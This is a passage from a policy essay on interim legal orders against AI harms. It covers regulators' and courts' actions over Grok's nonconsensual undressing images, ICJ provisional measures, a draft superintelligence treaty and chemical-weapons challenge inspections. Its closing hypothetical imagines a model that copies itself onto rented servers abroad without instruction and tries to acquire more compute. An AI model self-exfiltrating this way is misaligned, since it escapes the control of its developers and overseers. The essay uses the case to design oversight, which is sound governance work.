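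The Commission's first step, an order to keep documents, needed much less evidence. A spokesman explained it by saying "we have doubts about your compliance", and added that the Commission had not opened a new formal investigation (GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*). Doubt is enough for such an order because keeping files is a small burden on X. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also lets the Commission impose interim measures if a breach is apparent at first sight and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users. In January the Commission used only its milder power to order that files be kept. The order expires on 31 December and the investigation is still undecided, so the Commission will have to extend the order or make sure that some other duty protects the files.

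Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to reply. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's changes on 15 January but continued the inquiry. It could have asked a court to make internet providers block X, even temporarily, but it reserves this for the most serious continuing cases. In October it narrowed the inquiry to illegal content, after X had fixed a fault that let unverified users see pornography. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) explains that Ofcom must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that X failed in its duties before it can issue even a provisional notice, which X may then contest. The OPCW used the same standard to name the Syrian air force publicly as an attacker, so one can tell little from the phrase about how much protection the accused gets without also knowing what happens after the standard is met.

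### The Amsterdam injunction

Offlimits, a Dutch centre on online sexual abuse, went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly for the harm being done (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*). X and Grok told the judge that they already had measures against nonconsensual nude images. But shortly before the hearing, Offlimits had used Grok to produce a video of an undressed person. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* reports that this one video helped persuade the court that there was reasonable doubt about the measures.

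The court banned Grok from generating images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent, and barred X from offering Grok while people could still misuse it this way. The penalty is €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million. A company would reach the cap after 100 days and might regard it as a tolerable expense. Offlimits (2026), which won the case, argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives.

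xAI has also won a temporary order. A Minnesota law in force since 1 August prohibits companies from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts free speech, and asked for an immediate halt three days before the law took effect. Сизов (2026), in *Суддя відхиляє прохання xAI заблокувати заборону Міннесоти на додатки для «оголення»*, quotes the judge's view that waiting almost three months after the law's signature suggested the harm was not immediate. On 2 October an appeals court suspended the law provisionally anyway (News.at's *US-Gericht stoppt KI-Nacktbild-Verbot nach Klage von Musks* (2026)). The first judge's point about delay applies to accusers too. A government that has kept a tip for six weeks can't credibly demand an order within six hours.

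### The International Court of Justice's test

The International Court of Justice calls its interim orders *provisional measures*. It asks four things before it makes one:

1. Does the Court appear to have jurisdiction?
2. Are the rights that the applicant wants to protect plausible?
3. Is there a link between those rights and the measures requested?
4. Is there an urgent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment?

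None of these requires the applicant to show that a breach probably happened. Myanmar argued in 2019 that such a serious charge should at least require some finding of genocidal intent at this stage, but the Court disagreed. It ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, preserve evidence and report back regularly. Almost seven years later, the Court ruled, on "fully conclusive" evidence, that Myanmar had committed genocide.

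The Gambia asked for that order on 11 November 2019 and got it on 23 January 2020, after 73 days. Ukraine asked for one against Russia on 26 February 2022, two days after the full-scale invasion, and the Court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations 18 days later, on 16 March. In 1999 the Court issued an order within a day when Germany tried to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand.

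Arizona executed LaGrand despite the Court's order. The Court held in 2001 that its provisional measures are binding, but it cannot enforce them. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine after the Court ordered it to stop. Myanmar filed the required reports, though human rights groups saw little improvement for the Rohingya. But Pakistan did not execute Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian it had convicted of spying, after the Court ordered a stay in 2017. States may find it easier to obey an order not to do one specific thing than an order to end a war, which is a reason to make AI orders narrow.

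The Ukrainian case also shows that the Court's first view can change. In 2024 the Court decided that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that the invasion itself violated the Genocide Convention, the claim on which it had based its order to stop fighting.

A model that copies itself across borders would fit the fourth condition well, because nobody can reliably recall copies once they have spread. But the first condition would be the obstacle today, because no AI treaty gives the Court jurisdiction.

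### Faster procedures

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would provide for rulings within hours or days. The treaty would also let states take protective action, including disrupting another country's attempt to build superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task). The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

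Some of the speed is realistic because the draft sets numerical limits. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and prohibits anyone from keeping computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100s (a leading AI chip in 2025) outside monitored sites. An inspector can count chips in a morning, whereas people could argue for weeks about what "autonomously" means.

The greater difficulty is who would rule. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China, so in the most important cases one of the two judges would also be the accused. If they deadlocked, the accuser might resort to protective action based on its own assessment of its own evidence. Israel attacked Iran a day after a finding that concerned only cooperation with inspectors, so a treaty that authorizes force in advance needs a much better check on the facts than a quick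 ruling. Scher and colleagues would reply that waiting is worse if the danger is human extinction. That supports fast inspections and shutdowns, but a mistaken attack on a nuclear power would still be just as dangerous.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quick procedure that does not involve force. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous or abusive. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. Within 12 hours of the arrival, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, but it can take up to 108 hours to let the team inside, and it may conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

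The record of departing vehicles is the part most worth copying for AI. A data centre could log all outgoing traffic from the moment an inspector requests access, even while lawyers dispute the request. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, though. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing, and the first request will look more hostile the longer states wait to make one. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by making short-notice visits routine.

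In the European Union, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer. If a test raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the market. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a decision, but the Commission can shorten this in an emergency. These powers apply only within the Union, while a copied model could spread beyond it.

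### The first 72 hours

Suppose a treaty forbids models from copying themselves without permission, and a duty officer can issue temporary orders at any hour. The probabilities below are invented. The thresholds come from comparing the harm of issuing an unwarranted order with the harm of failing to issue a warranted one.

| Hour | What investigators learn | Probability of a breach | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
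| 0 | A cloud company in country B reports that a model seems to have installed itself on rented servers and is trying to rent more in country C | 5% | Preserve logs in all three countries (threshold 1%) |
| 6 | The weights on the servers match those of a developer in country A | 24% | Disconnect the servers, stop the agent's run and send inspectors to the developer (10%) |
| 24 | The developer's logs show an agent starting the transfer, with no instruction to do so | 72% | Suspend all use of the model as an agent (50%) |
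| 48 | The developer produces a dated work order in which an engineer approved the first copy | 20% | Lift the suspension, but keep the servers disconnected |
| 72 | A review panel hears both sides | | Confirm, change or end each order |

The matching weights have a likelihood ratio of only 6 here because a thief could have put the same weights on the servers. The logs have a ratio of 8. The work order divides the odds by 10, but it doesn't clear the developer because it doesn't explain the attempt to rent servers in country C.

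Disconnecting the servers requires relatively little evidence because it harms few people and directly stops the copies from spreading. Suspending the model requires better evidence because it would interrupt service for thousands of customers and wouldn't affect any copy that had already left. No one makes a finding of breach during these three days.

The plan is weak if the model rents servers in a country outside the treaty, because the duty officer can then only ask that government for help.

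### Keeping temporary orders temporary

Malaysia's block had no end date and was to last until effective safeguards were in place. A fixed expiry is safer. In American federal courts, an emergency order made without notice to the other side expires after at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. An AI order could work the same way, with fresh reasons required for each renewal and a review within 72 hours by people who did not issue the order. The issuing body should also state at the start what test the developer must pass, so that it does not lift the order too early on the basis of a promise.

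The steps should be reversible. In the example, the duty officer disconnects the copies rather than deleting them, so the developer can get its property back and investigators keep their evidence.

Those harmed by a mistaken interim order should also be compensated. English courts usually require a party seeking an interim injunction to promise to compensate the other side if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. If an AI treaty required this promise of every accuser, poorer countries would be afraid to report suspected violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a milder rule, under which a state that abuses challenge inspections may have to bear some of the cost. An AI treaty could similarly charge accusers who lied or were reckless, and cover honest errors from a common fund.

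Compensation can't easily repair a reputation, and critics of interim measures argue that the public will treat a temporary order as a verdict. This happened in January 2024, when the International Court of Justice ordered provisional measures in South Africa's genocide case against Israel and many news reports said it had found genocide plausible. Joan Donoghue, who had presided over the Court, later told the BBC that the Court had not made that finding. It had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, and that this right was at risk.

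The objection has less force in the Grok case, because anyone on X could see the images and judge them without a regulator's help. It would be much stronger for a laboratory whose agents nobody outside can observe, since the order might be all the public hears about them. An order to preserve logs could stay confidential, because it harms nobody and announcing it would add nothing. When a suspension has to be public, the announcement should give the standard applied and state that the body has made no finding, as Ofcom did when it set aside the part of its inquiry about children.

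Careful wording won't help much if the final decision never comes. For almost seven years, the order against Myanmar was the Court's only assessment of the evidence. A treaty should therefore set a deadline for the body's decision, perhaps six months, after which a suspension lapses. The time limit would have to pause whenever the developer withheld evidence, or a guilty developer could withhold it until the suspension lapsed.
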